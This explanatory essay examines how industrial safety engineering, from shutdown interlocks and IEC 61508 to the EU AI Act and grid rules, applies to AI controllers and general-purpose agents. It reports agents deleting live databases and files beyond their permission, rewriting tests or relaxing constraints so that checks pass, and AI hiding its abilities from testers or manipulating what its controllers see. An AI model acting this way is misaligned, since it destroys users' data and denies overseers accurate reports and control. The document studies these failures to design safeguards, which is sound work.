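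Limits on an AI agent's commands are safer when they are enforced close to the motor. Suppose an instrument has a motor that moves a sample towards a fragile detector, and the two must stay at least 5 millimetres apart. If the agent requests a gap of 2 millimetres, the motor's firmware can reject the command, whatever route it took. A limit in the agent's tool works only if the command goes through that tool. An agent that can also write and run code on the same computer might send a command straight to the control library, without intending to evade the limit. This is a practical concern because Du and colleagues recommend keeping some direct access to individual devices for diagnosis and setup.

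Du and colleagues also reduce the number of ways an agent can make mistakes. An agent that needs an image gets one tool that takes images at given positions, so it does not have to move the motors, open the shutter and read the detector separately. Developers can then test the sequence once. The agent can issue only approved types of command, at a limited rate, and only while no one else is controlling the equipment. An operator can override it immediately.

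Two commands that are each safe alone can conflict if they arrive together, for example if one moves a motor that the other is still using. The tools should therefore include a software interlock that marks equipment as busy and rejects further commands until it is free. The particle accelerator's control software already has signals that show when a program is changing the hardware, and these prevent another automated process from starting.

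For steps that cannot be undone or that change the state of an instrument, operators should be able to require their own approval before each command is sent. The system logs every command and its result. Du and colleagues add that an agent's memory of an earlier approval must never replace the approval record. This prevents an agent from treating yesterday's approval of a movement as still valid today, even if it remembers that approval correctly. It also guards against an agent reporting a task as complete when the equipment shows otherwise.

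An agent may also propose changes to its stored procedures after an experiment, but experts have to evaluate and approve the changes, and keep the old version in case the new one is worse. Without this review, one operator's unusual workaround could become the normal procedure for everyone.

The paper offers recommendations from people who build these systems, so it is better evidence of how careful engineers limit an agent than of how often those limits work. A mistake at an X-ray instrument can damage an expensive detector, but it is less dangerous than a mistake at a site that stores thousands of cubic metres of petrol.

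### Which rules bind and which advise

Companies that want to go further face a mixture of laws, technical standards and official advice. The main ones differ greatly in legal force.

| Rule | Legal force |
|---|---|
| Guidance from nine security agencies on AI in operational technology | Voluntary |
| IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems | Voluntary in itself, but laws, regulators and contracts often rely on it |
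| ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI and functional safety | Information only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its planned successor | Still in development at the latest confirmed stage, and voluntary once published |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with most duties for high-risk systems still to come |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 |
| US rules for nuclear plants and grid operators | Binding, but not written for AI |

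### What the nine agencies advise

The most direct official advice is in the December 2025 guidance by CISA and eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and a model can invent a plausible but false answer.

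At the depot, this advice would rule out asking a language model whether the high-high trip should close the valve, but not using one to summarise maintenance records. Cases in between are harder to judge. If the model generates a message telling a technician that a sensor does not need testing this month, that message is arguably a safety decision, even though the model did not operate the equipment.

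The agencies are less strict about other kinds of control, advising companies only to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They are concerned about delay as well as safety, and warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before operators notice it.

How much a human in the loop helps depends on how often the AI makes decisions. A controller that changes its settings every five minutes, as Google's did, makes 144 decisions in a 12-hour shift. An operator who had to approve each one would probably soon approve them out of habit, so it is better to reserve approval for a few important steps, such as a change to the tank's limits. The agencies' guidance supports this selective approach. Where AI changes the control program itself, for example, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's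 state to add points where a person has to intervene.

CISA and its partners also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They advise companies to set thresholds for switching in advance, such as a fall in the accuracy of the AI's output, and to make sure staff keep the skills they would need afterwards. This is sound advice, but it takes more work than it appears to, because the old controller has to stay installed, maintained and up to date with changes to the plant. If engineers replace a pump and retune only the AI, the fallback may no longer work when they need it.

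The agencies prefer that plants send data out to an AI system rather than give it a permanent connection into the plant. This is easy when the AI only gives advice, because it needs only readings, but it rules out direct control from the cloud, which requires sending commands back in. A company that wants direct AI control has to accept the extra route for attackers or run the AI on site.

False alarms can cause trouble even when a system is only advisory, so the agencies want companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 50 generators every month for signs of failure, and three failures develop in a year. If the model catches all three but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 597 checks, it raises about 33 alarms, of which only one in 11 is real. Maintenance staff would have good reason to start ignoring the alarms, even though the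 model is right in 95 per cent of its checks.

### What IEC 61508 says about AI

The nine agencies point out that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required of plants. The most important of these is IEC 61508, which covers protection systems such as the trip on the petrol tank. It does not stop a company from using AI in the basic control system, but IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction the company may claim for that system to a factor of ten.

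The standard's part on software, IEC 61508-3, has tables of programming techniques with a recommendation for each safety integrity level (SIL). According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, AI is "not recommended" above SIL 1, and at SIL 1 the standard recommends neither for nor against it. The standard defines "not recommended" to mean that a company using the technique anyway should explain why in its safety plan and get the assessor's agreement, so AI is strongly discouraged above SIL 1 but not banned. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) therefore overstates the restriction when it describes AI as previously forbidden in this industry, at least under IEC 61508.

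The entry is also narrower than people often assume. Its full heading is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which refers to a program that works out how to respond when something goes wrong. The 2010 edition predates the current use of deep neural networks, so the committee had no reason to consider a network that recognises a person in a picture. Engineers can reasonably infer from the entry that the committee was cautious about AI in general, but it doesn't set a rule for every use of AI. The committee has put the entry under review for a future edition.

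The European standard for railway software lists AI and machine learning in its table of design techniques. A draft amendment in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* would clarify that the table mainly covers the design of safety functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. It would also give examples of how railways could use AI in work that isn't safety-critical.

### Inside the safeguard, outside it or on the drawing board

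*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), a technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives more detailed advice. It distinguishes three uses of AI. AI can be part of a safety function, for example a camera system that stops a robot when it recognises a person. AI can also control equipment while a conventional safety function protects people from that equipment, as the trip does if AI runs the inlet valve. Finally, engineers can use AI to design a safety function that contains no AI.

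The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024), an Indian edition identical to the ISO/IEC report, further divides these uses into levels. The depot examples are hypothetical.

| Level | Role of the AI | At the fuel depot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within a safety system | A neural network watches the tank by camera and closes the shutdown valve |
| A2 | Works within a safety system but doesn't make its decisions | A program warns that a level sensor is drifting |
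| B1 and B2 | Helps only during development | A language model drafts the program for the trip |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller changes how often the tank needs the trip |
| D | Is outside and cannot affect it, because of separation and limits on its behaviour | A planning program runs on an isolated computer |

The line between levels C and D matters most for an AI controller. A controller with no connection to the trip can still affect safety, because a worse controller causes more overfills even if the trip is unchanged, as the earlier tank calculation showed. The report gives a change in the number of demands on a safety system as an example of level C, so a company that places its controller at level D only because it is wired separately from the trip may be classifying it wrongly.

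The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II also needs other methods that engineers can identify, such as extra testing. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. One system can contain more than one class. For example, the code that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

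Together, the two scales give a rough guide. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class, and the AI may keep learning while it operates. At levels A to C, the scheme allows learning only during development, and the report found no adequate methods for Class III technology. A controller that kept retraining itself while filling our tank would therefore not fit the scheme, but a fixed version might. This distinction is sensible because tests done before retraining may prove little about the controller afterwards. The scheme is only an example, and companies are free to use another.

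The classes depend on whether suitable methods exist, and people disagree about that. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a comment on the report, Ladkin (2024) calls it an open question how engineers can verify machine-learning parts of safety-critical systems. Part of the difficulty is specifying what the system must do. The report gives the example of a system that has to detect every pedestrian on a road. Engineers would have to define "pedestrian", including cases such as a person in a wheelchair, before they could test the system. The designers of a level switch only have to choose a height.

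This makes the second use, a conventional safeguard around AI-controlled equipment, the easiest to defend at present. The report describes supervision functions that keep an AI system within safe limits, like the runtime monitors used around neural networks. According to the report, a monitor could also use AI if it differs enough from the system it checks. Two networks trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, so the report recommends using different training data as well as different programs. An earlier ISO report (2021) also covers machine learning in machines designed to act within specific limits.

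A joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing a more formal successor, TS 22440, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The first part will contain requirements, the second guidance and the third examples. ISO registered the first part as a project in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* shows that the third was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Companies that want to put AI inside a trip today therefore have to agree on much of the evidence with their own assessor.

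### What European law will require

The EU AI Act is the broadest binding law on the subject. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Makers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep logs, document the design, and test accuracy and robustness. They must also let people oversee the system and stop it in a safe state. Experience with aircraft and grids shows that a safe stop will be much easier to provide for a water pump than for a power network.

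These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because the supporting standards and some national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists directly, including critical infrastructure (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For AI built into regulated products such as lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

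Whether the amended law covers a controller depends largely on how it defines "safety component". The definition includes any component meant to prevent harm to people or property, and any whose failure would endanger them. AI that a company uses solely to improve performance, efficiency or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A program that saves electricity by adjusting the pumps in a town's water supply is probably exempt if the worst it can do is waste electricity. If it could stop the flow of disinfectant and make people ill, it is not exempt, even if it was marketed and bought only to cut costs. An independent safeguard might change this, since a failure that the safeguard reliably catches arguably endangers nobody. The law is not explicit on this point, and companies may well argue about it. Our petrol depot appears to fall outside this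 part of the Act because petrol is not on the list of critical infrastructure, but other European laws on major industrial hazards still apply to such sites.

If a manufacturer puts the first unit of a model on the market before the rules start, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. High-risk systems for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption avoids forcing companies to replace equipment that works, but it also gives them a reason to postpone improvements. A controller released in November 2027 could remain outside the rules for decades, while a safer version released in 2028 would have to meet them.

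Machines now come under different rules. A factory robot with an AI system that detects people could have fallen under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for such systems. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the change as an exemption from direct application of the AI Act. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

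The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so it will apply without those additions for up to a year and a half. But it already has some rules for machines that learn. Their control systems must not make a machine act outside its defined task and range of movement. The limit on movement is a legal requirement for execution-level safety. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. If machine learning performs a safety function and can change its own behaviour, an independent body has to assess it.

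### Nuclear plants and power grids

Nuclear regulators have published more advice than rules about AI. In its AI plan for 2023 to 2027, the NRC describes a scale of autonomy from AI that informs people, through AI that acts under supervision, to AI that makes decisions without human involvement. In 2024, regulators from the United States, Britain and Canada published a joint paper on developing AI for nuclear use. It encourages companies to consider both how autonomous a system is and how serious its failure would be but, like the NRC plan, creates no new requirements.

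The older rules already restrict AI considerably. The NRC's design criteria require a reactor's protection system to be separate enough from its control systems that a control fault still leaves adequate protection. US rules for existing reactors also allow only licensed operators to work the controls, and a language model cannot hold a licence. Conventional automatic control is allowed, so a company could argue that a trained controller is another automatic device, but it would have to convince the NRC that the device was acceptable. A presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months, so the wording of these rules may change, but the reasons for separating protection from control would still apply.

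Grid rules are similar. In North America, NERC's mandatory standards require the organisations that run the transmission grid to staff their real-time control desks with certified operators. A company therefore cannot simply replace those operators with an AI agent, though the requirement does not prevent it from using AI for forecasts or recommendations, and protective relays have always acted without human approval. Other NERC standards require controls on who and what can connect to important grid computers, and these would apply to an AI system as they do to any other software.

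Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance in 2025 on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector. The guidance is advisory, and companies remain responsible for meeting their existing legal and licence duties when they use AI. A British network company that let an AI system open the wrong breaker would therefore be as responsible for the power cut as if one of its engineers had opened it.

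## How far does industrial practice carry over to general-purpose AI agents?

The controller at a petrol depot can only operate a few valves and pumps. A general-purpose AI agent, a language model with access to a computer, can write programs, change files, send messages and spend money, and its user may not know beforehand which of these a task will require. Some researchers want to put industrial safeguards between such agents and the systems they act on. Others think the comparison fails because nobody can specify what an open-ended agent should do.

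AI companies have so far concentrated on the model. They publish frameworks that set capability thresholds and commit the company to safeguards once a model crosses one. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that this work "makes the model secure, not the system safe". An industrial depot that examined its operators carefully but had no automatic trip would have the same gap.

### A breaker and a database

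In April 2026 an AI agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, a blog post by Smith (2026), says the agent was doing a routine job for a startup called PocketOS when it found a cloud access key in the company's code. It used the key to delete the live database and its backups.

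Suppose the same agent worked in a grid control centre and mistakenly decided to open breaker 12. The control protocol would give it two commands for each breaker, open and close. Select-before-operate would not catch a bad decision, so the breaker would open and customers would lose power. A dispatcher could then close it again, and the synchronism check would block a badly timed closing.

The key at PocketOS let the agent destroy both the data and the means of recovering it. A spare key in a manager's drawer defeats a trapped-key interlock in the same way, however good the locks are.

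A database is in one respect easier to protect than a breaker, because a company can copy data but not a generator. A database service could respond to a delete command by disconnecting the database and keeping it for a week, at the cost of a week's storage. In November 2026 the law professor William Baude lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes after asking Claude to renumber pages. He got them back because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). Backups need proof tests, as level switches do, because they can fail when needed. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer whose agent mistook the live database for the test one, and whose backups restored only part of the data.

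Industrial safeguards work well on the petrol tank because the tank meets five conditions. An agent with broad access meets few of them, but its owner can bring it closer to meeting the others.

| Condition | Petrol tank | Agent with broad access | What brings the agent closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actuators | An inlet valve and a shutdown valve | Every command that its tools and passwords allow | A few narrow tools and no stray passwords |
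| Measurable hazard | Level in metres | Anyone can count deleted files or euros, but not the harm in a misleading email | Limits on amounts, recipients and speed |
| Known safe state | Valve shut, fuel still | Stopping may leave a job half done | Copies, delays and a planned way to back out |
| Safeguard out of the controller's reach | Separate sensor, logic and valve | The check may run on the agent's own computer | A check under an account the agent can't use |
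| Low demand rate | One upset in ten years | Possibly several a month | Less authority, or fewer agents that have it |

A company that wants an agent to pay invoices or maintain one program can make most of these changes. They are much harder to make for a general-purpose assistant, because people buy it to do almost anything and each restriction removes some of what they are paying for.

The demand rate is the easiest condition to overlook. Suppose a company's agent takes 200 actions each working day, and one in 1,000 would destroy something valuable. That makes 50 demands on its safeguard a year. If the safeguard misses one in 100, the company suffers a loss every two years. With 100 such agents, it suffers 50 losses a year. To cut this to one loss in ten years, it would need a safeguard that fails once in 50,000 demands, whereas protection functions at SIL 3 fail at best once in 10,000.

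Shu and Wei measure a decision-maker's power by multiplying the rate of its decisions by their average impact and by the number of places where they take effect. They argue that dangerous technologies used to spread slowly because each new site needed equipment and specialists, whereas a company can copy an AI agent at little cost.

Agents also act too fast for anyone to watch. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that Claude Code, a programming agent, allegedly deleted about 470 files a second. According to Cross, the developer had told it to change only a test copy, but it misjudged where that copy ended because of a link between folders. A limit of 100 deletions a minute, enforced outside the agent, would have limited the loss to about 170 files in the same time.

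### Which actions can anyone undo?

An agent that had to wait for approval before every action would be of little use, so its owner needs to know which actions should require approval. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into classes, from those that change nothing in the outside world to those that nobody can undo at an acceptable cost. The paper treats the share of a task's actions that are reversible as fixed by the agent's tools and known before the task begins.

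However, a fixed label can mislead, because the same action can have different consequences at different times. Deleting a database is reversible only while a backup exists. Similarly, the open valve on the petrol tank did no harm until the tank was full.

*POLAR* (2026) handles this better by checking some of its labels against the current state. An action with an exact inverse scores w, a weight attached to its label. An action that can be compensated for at a loss scores w × (1 − loss). One that is reversible only within some bound scores w while the bound holds and 0 afterwards. Actions that use something up or have effects outside the system score 0.

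When w is 1, a hotel booking with free cancellation until Friday scores 1 until then and 0 afterwards. A ticket refundable minus a 10 per cent fee scores 0.9, and a sent email scores 0.

One alternative that *POLAR* uses for comparison is to prompt a language model for a one-word answer on whether a proposed action is reversible. The answer may reflect general knowledge about databases but not the fact that somebody removed the backup yesterday. A weakness of *POLAR*'s own method is that someone has to label every tool correctly, and a wrong label gives the same wrong score every time.

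### Permission for one exact action

The most detailed proposal for holding a risky step comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*. Their execution grant is a permission that covers one exact action and works once. For a payment, the sequence would run roughly as follows:

1. A trusted person or program turns the user's request into a structured record, such as "pay supplier A's March invoice, up to €5,000".
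2. The agent proposes one complete payment, with the exact amount, account and recipient.
3. A checker compares the proposal with the record, with the company's fixed rules, and with local rules that can add restrictions but never remove any. It also looks for evidence, such as a manager's approval. If any required evidence is missing, unclear, expired or contradictory, it refuses.
4. If everything passes, a separate step issues the grant.
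5. The payment system checks that the grant still applies, makes the payment and marks the grant as used, all in one indivisible step.

If the agent changes the recipient after the check, the grant no longer matches. If the approval expires before the payment goes out, the last check fails. The indivisible final step addresses the same gap D'Agati and colleagues found on their conveyor, where conditions changed between the check and the movement.

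Wu and colleagues, who all work for the same security company, tested a small reference program that handles only money transfers. It gave the specified result in all 34 fixed cases and all 15 tests of altered or expired grants. In each of 100 trials, the program received 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. These results are good evidence that the rules are consistent enough to program. Wu and colleagues left infrastructure changes and physical equipment for future work.

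They acknowledge that the record may misstate what the user wanted, that the evidence may be false, like the readings that led BC Hydro's relay to permit a bad closing, and that a grant may not cover every route to the same effect. Even if PocketOS had required a grant for every deletion through the agent's approved tools, the stray key would still have given the agent access to the database.

Other systems restrict an agent's general permissions instead of approving single actions. One of these, Progent, checks every tool call against rules about the tool and its inputs. It automatically accepts changes that narrow the agent's permissions, but changes that widen them need separate approval.

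*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. In one experiment, with two models and four software set-ups, a gate blocked destructive commands until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The gate reduced this over-correction by about 72 per cent.

That is a large effect for a simple device, but it reduces the problem by a factor of only 3.5, and the lowest safety integrity level starts at 10. A user who is wrong about the mistake may also confirm twice, and people who confirm requests all day tend to approve them out of habit. For this kind of error, improving the decision-maker worked almost as well as blocking the action. A written instruction to find new evidence before undoing finished work cut over-correction by 69 per cent, only slightly less than the gate did, and left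 fewer false confessions.

### Does anyone know what the agent should do?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued since 2021 that AI safety should adopt the practices of other engineering fields, and has called rejecting them wholesale "one of the dumbest mistakes" that clever people have made. In 2022 he called for hundreds of pages of specifications setting out, for each area of use, how an AI should behave and how much error is acceptable. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose former colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a solar probe, replies to him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026).

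Byrnes says those colleagues knew exactly what a device had to do and the conditions it would face. They understood it well enough to predict its performance from its parts, and they checked those predictions against measurements from many tests. None of this seems possible for an AI that could start and run a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification for a cloud computing business in 1994, because nobody had invented one. An AI that can find such opportunities is valuable because its owner does not know what it should do next.

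Byrnes still considers the practices of high-reliability engineering the bare minimum, because there will be no second attempt if such AIs behave unacceptably the first time they operate freely and have a chance to entrench their power. He says that he does not know how to apply those practices.

One commenter suggests using Nancy Leveson's methods, in which designers specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the states in which those outcomes are possible, without having to specify everything the system does. If lightning must not strike a device, for example, they design it so that it is never outdoors in a thunderstorm. Another commenter suggests using the law as a ready-made list of things an AI must not do.

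Byrnes had already addressed this idea in the post, arguing that nobody knows how to be confident, by an engineer's standard, that an AI will obey even "don't break the law". An AI that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it follows the spirit instead, the list needs only one item, "Don't do bad things", but making an AI obey that is just as unsolved.

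This argument is strong against Achiam's specification but weaker against an interlock. A level switch doesn't depend on the controller obeying a rule, so it works even if the controller ignores both the letter and the spirit of the rule. But interlocks leave loopholes of another kind. An agent that can't overfill the tank can still put diesel in it, and an agent with internet access has far more routes to its goal than anyone can block. Forbidding outcomes at the point of action therefore works better the fewer routes there are, and the AI in Byrnes's example has almost unlimited routes.

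In another exchange, a commenter proposes starting with a model that is 99.99 per cent reliable at particular jobs. Byrnes compares this to a car that works almost perfectly on a warm, dry indoor track and then has to drive fast in cold rain. He accepts that language models can become that reliable in familiar situations, but points out that nobody has yet built one that users can't trick into breaking its rules. This favours separate safeguards for narrow work, such as a payment limit, which still applies when the model faces an unfamiliar situation or has been tricked.

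A third commenter hopes that if 99.9 per cent of AI agents behave well, engineers could build a safe system by combining them, as they do with imperfect sensors. If three agents vote and each is wrong once in 1,000 times, the majority would be wrong about three times in a million, provided their errors are independent. If the agents share just 5 per cent of their errors, that rises to about 53 times in a million, and copies of one model probably share much more than 5 per cent.

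### When the agent sets the problem

The safeguard described so far compares an action with a limit. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI agents in energy systems, raises the difficulty that the agent may also choose the limit.

Grid dispatchers use optimisation programs to find the cheapest way to meet demand without breaking any constraint. Sometimes no solution exists, and a dispatcher has to decide which constraints to relax. Zhang and colleagues expect agents to take over this work because variable wind and solar power makes such cases more frequent. A conventional controller works within constraints that someone else has set, so a check can detect when it breaks one. An agent that relaxes a constraint also changes the limit that the check uses to detect violations.

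Suppose a power line has a limit of 1,000 megawatts, but every plan that meets demand requires it to carry 1,040. The agent raises the limit in the problem to 1,050, and the program returns a plan at 1,040. A checker that takes its limit from the agent's problem finds 10 megawatts to spare, while one with its own copy of the original limit finds an overload of 40. Similarly, a programming agent asked to make a program pass its tests could rewrite the tests.

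A relay on the line provides partial protection because it has its own setting and measures the real current. But some constraints have no relay to enforce them. Suppose an agent lowers the required spare generating capacity from 500 megawatts to 300. No relay trips, and the grid runs normally until a 450-megawatt power station fails and leaves it 150 megawatts short.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a safety veto on the optimisation problem the agent poses, instead of on the action. People would decide in advance which kinds of problem the agent may pose and which constraints it may relax. A separate check would enforce those limits before the optimisation begins. Zhang and colleagues also want to keep the agent out of protection that acts within milliseconds or seconds, where its variability is a disadvantage.

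The paper predicts failure modes and reports no experiments, but its argument about the baseline follows from simple logic and applies well beyond energy. The paper's claim that a company gains nothing unless it hands over the whole cycle of work is less convincing, because Google's first cooling system only advised operators and the company still reported large savings.

Two of its other recommendations come directly from industrial practice. An agent should perform well in rare conditions before it gets more autonomy, since thousands of uneventful hours are little evidence of how it would handle an emergency. Companies should also disconnect the agent periodically and measure whether the staff on duty can take over in time.

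### An agent that changes after the tests

A relay that passes its test today will probably behave the same way tomorrow. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives several reasons why this assumption fails for AI. The supplier may update the model outside the owner's control, the model can develop abilities that no requirement mentioned, and a change to the instructions or tools can alter the risk. An owner would have to treat each of these like a modification to the plant and repeat the relevant tests.

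In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) consider agents that can modify how they learn. They argue that limits on behaviour cover only what such an agent does now. The agent might keep passing every test while corrections have less and less effect on it. They want designers to preserve its capacity to learn from future corrections, which they call teachability.

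Their evidence so far is a toy experiment. A small learning program that trained past a set budget kept almost the same accuracy, 91.5 per cent instead of 91.7, but gained about 12 per cent less from a later correction. Even without the extra training, the correction added only half a percentage point, and the reported spread was nearly as large, so the result illustrates the idea but does little to confirm it.

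Wang and colleagues argue for teachability but concede that hard limits are often the best immediate defence. A trip on the petrol tank works even if the controller has stopped learning altogether, and the company can replace that controller. The argument for teachability is stronger where no trip exists, because people find unforeseen harms by seeing them happen and then need to be able to correct the system. Wang and colleagues agree fully with industrial engineers that the gate that approves an agent's changes to itself must be outside the agent's reach, since otherwise the agent can change the gate too.

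People can also weaken a limit without any help from the agent. Shu and Wei describe a typical sequence in which a company first automates recommendations, then low-risk actions, then exceptions, and finally the granting of access. Each step saves time, but the company also cuts staff and lets the old procedures decay, which makes the change hard to reverse. Shu and Wei present this as a prediction and have no data on it. Researchers could test it, for example by measuring how often people still override the AI. The sequence resembles what happened at Buncefield, where supervisors came to rely on alarms as a routine way to stop filling.

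The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) asks whether "guardrails", the popular name for limits on AI, is too simple an idea, and draws on safety engineering for more specific controls. How well a limit works can depend on how people use the system, which the word "guardrail" does not suggest. For example, a limit of €1,000 per payment does not prevent ten payments of €900. Industrial safeguards also depend on how people use them, as the missing padlock at Buncefield showed, so anyone who adopts the devices should also adopt the inspections, records and training that go with them.

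### The AI as the process under control

Most of the safeguards described so far stand between an AI controller and some equipment. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) instead apply Leveson's method to a system in which people are the controller and the AI is part of the process they are trying to control. A command to shut the AI down is then a control action, and it can be unsafe in the usual ways, such as being given too late or not at all.

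They work through each part of the control loop and list reasons why control might fail:

- The people in charge may be too slow, or may depend on the AI so heavily that they are unwilling to switch it off.
- They may have a wrong picture of the AI, perhaps because it hid some of its abilities during testing.
- They may drop a precaution after a lucky period without accidents.
- The AI may reject a genuine command by treating the person who sent it as an impostor.

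One commenter on Byrnes's post suggests an isolated switch that cuts power to a data centre, which would be far easier to understand than the AI inside. Barrett and colleagues' list shows that somebody would still have to notice the danger in time and be willing to act.

They tried the method on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and found it straightforward to apply. They did not compare it with other methods or address alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goals. They also left open whether the method would work for AI more capable than people. They noted that people already control organisations that know more than any of their managers, though an AI may act much faster and deceive on a larger scale.

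The biggest difference between an AI agent and a plant is in the feedback. Petrol does not interfere with its own gauge, but Barrett and colleagues consider an AI that manipulates the information its controllers receive. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer, makes a related point about hidden failures, which proof tests are meant to find. Developers sometimes test a model by staging an opportunity for it to deceive them. If they then train the model to pass such tests, they may teach it to conceal the deception, which would turn a visible failure into a hidden one. A level switch cannot pass a proof test this way, because it has no means of distinguishing the test from a real overfill.

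The engineer thinks that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for AI smarter than people, because there are no records of past failures and no detailed models of causes. The essay instead uses a survey of AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5 to 10 per cent. A well-run refinery might accept a risk of one death in 10,000 years from a single source. Comparing the two figures gives only a rough sense of scale, because the survey is a collection of opinions.

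According to the essay, mature industries do not start an operation unless they can show that it is safe enough. This rule does not need precise numbers. Barrett and colleagues think their method could similarly help designers recognise that nobody would be able to control a planned system, and that they should not build it.
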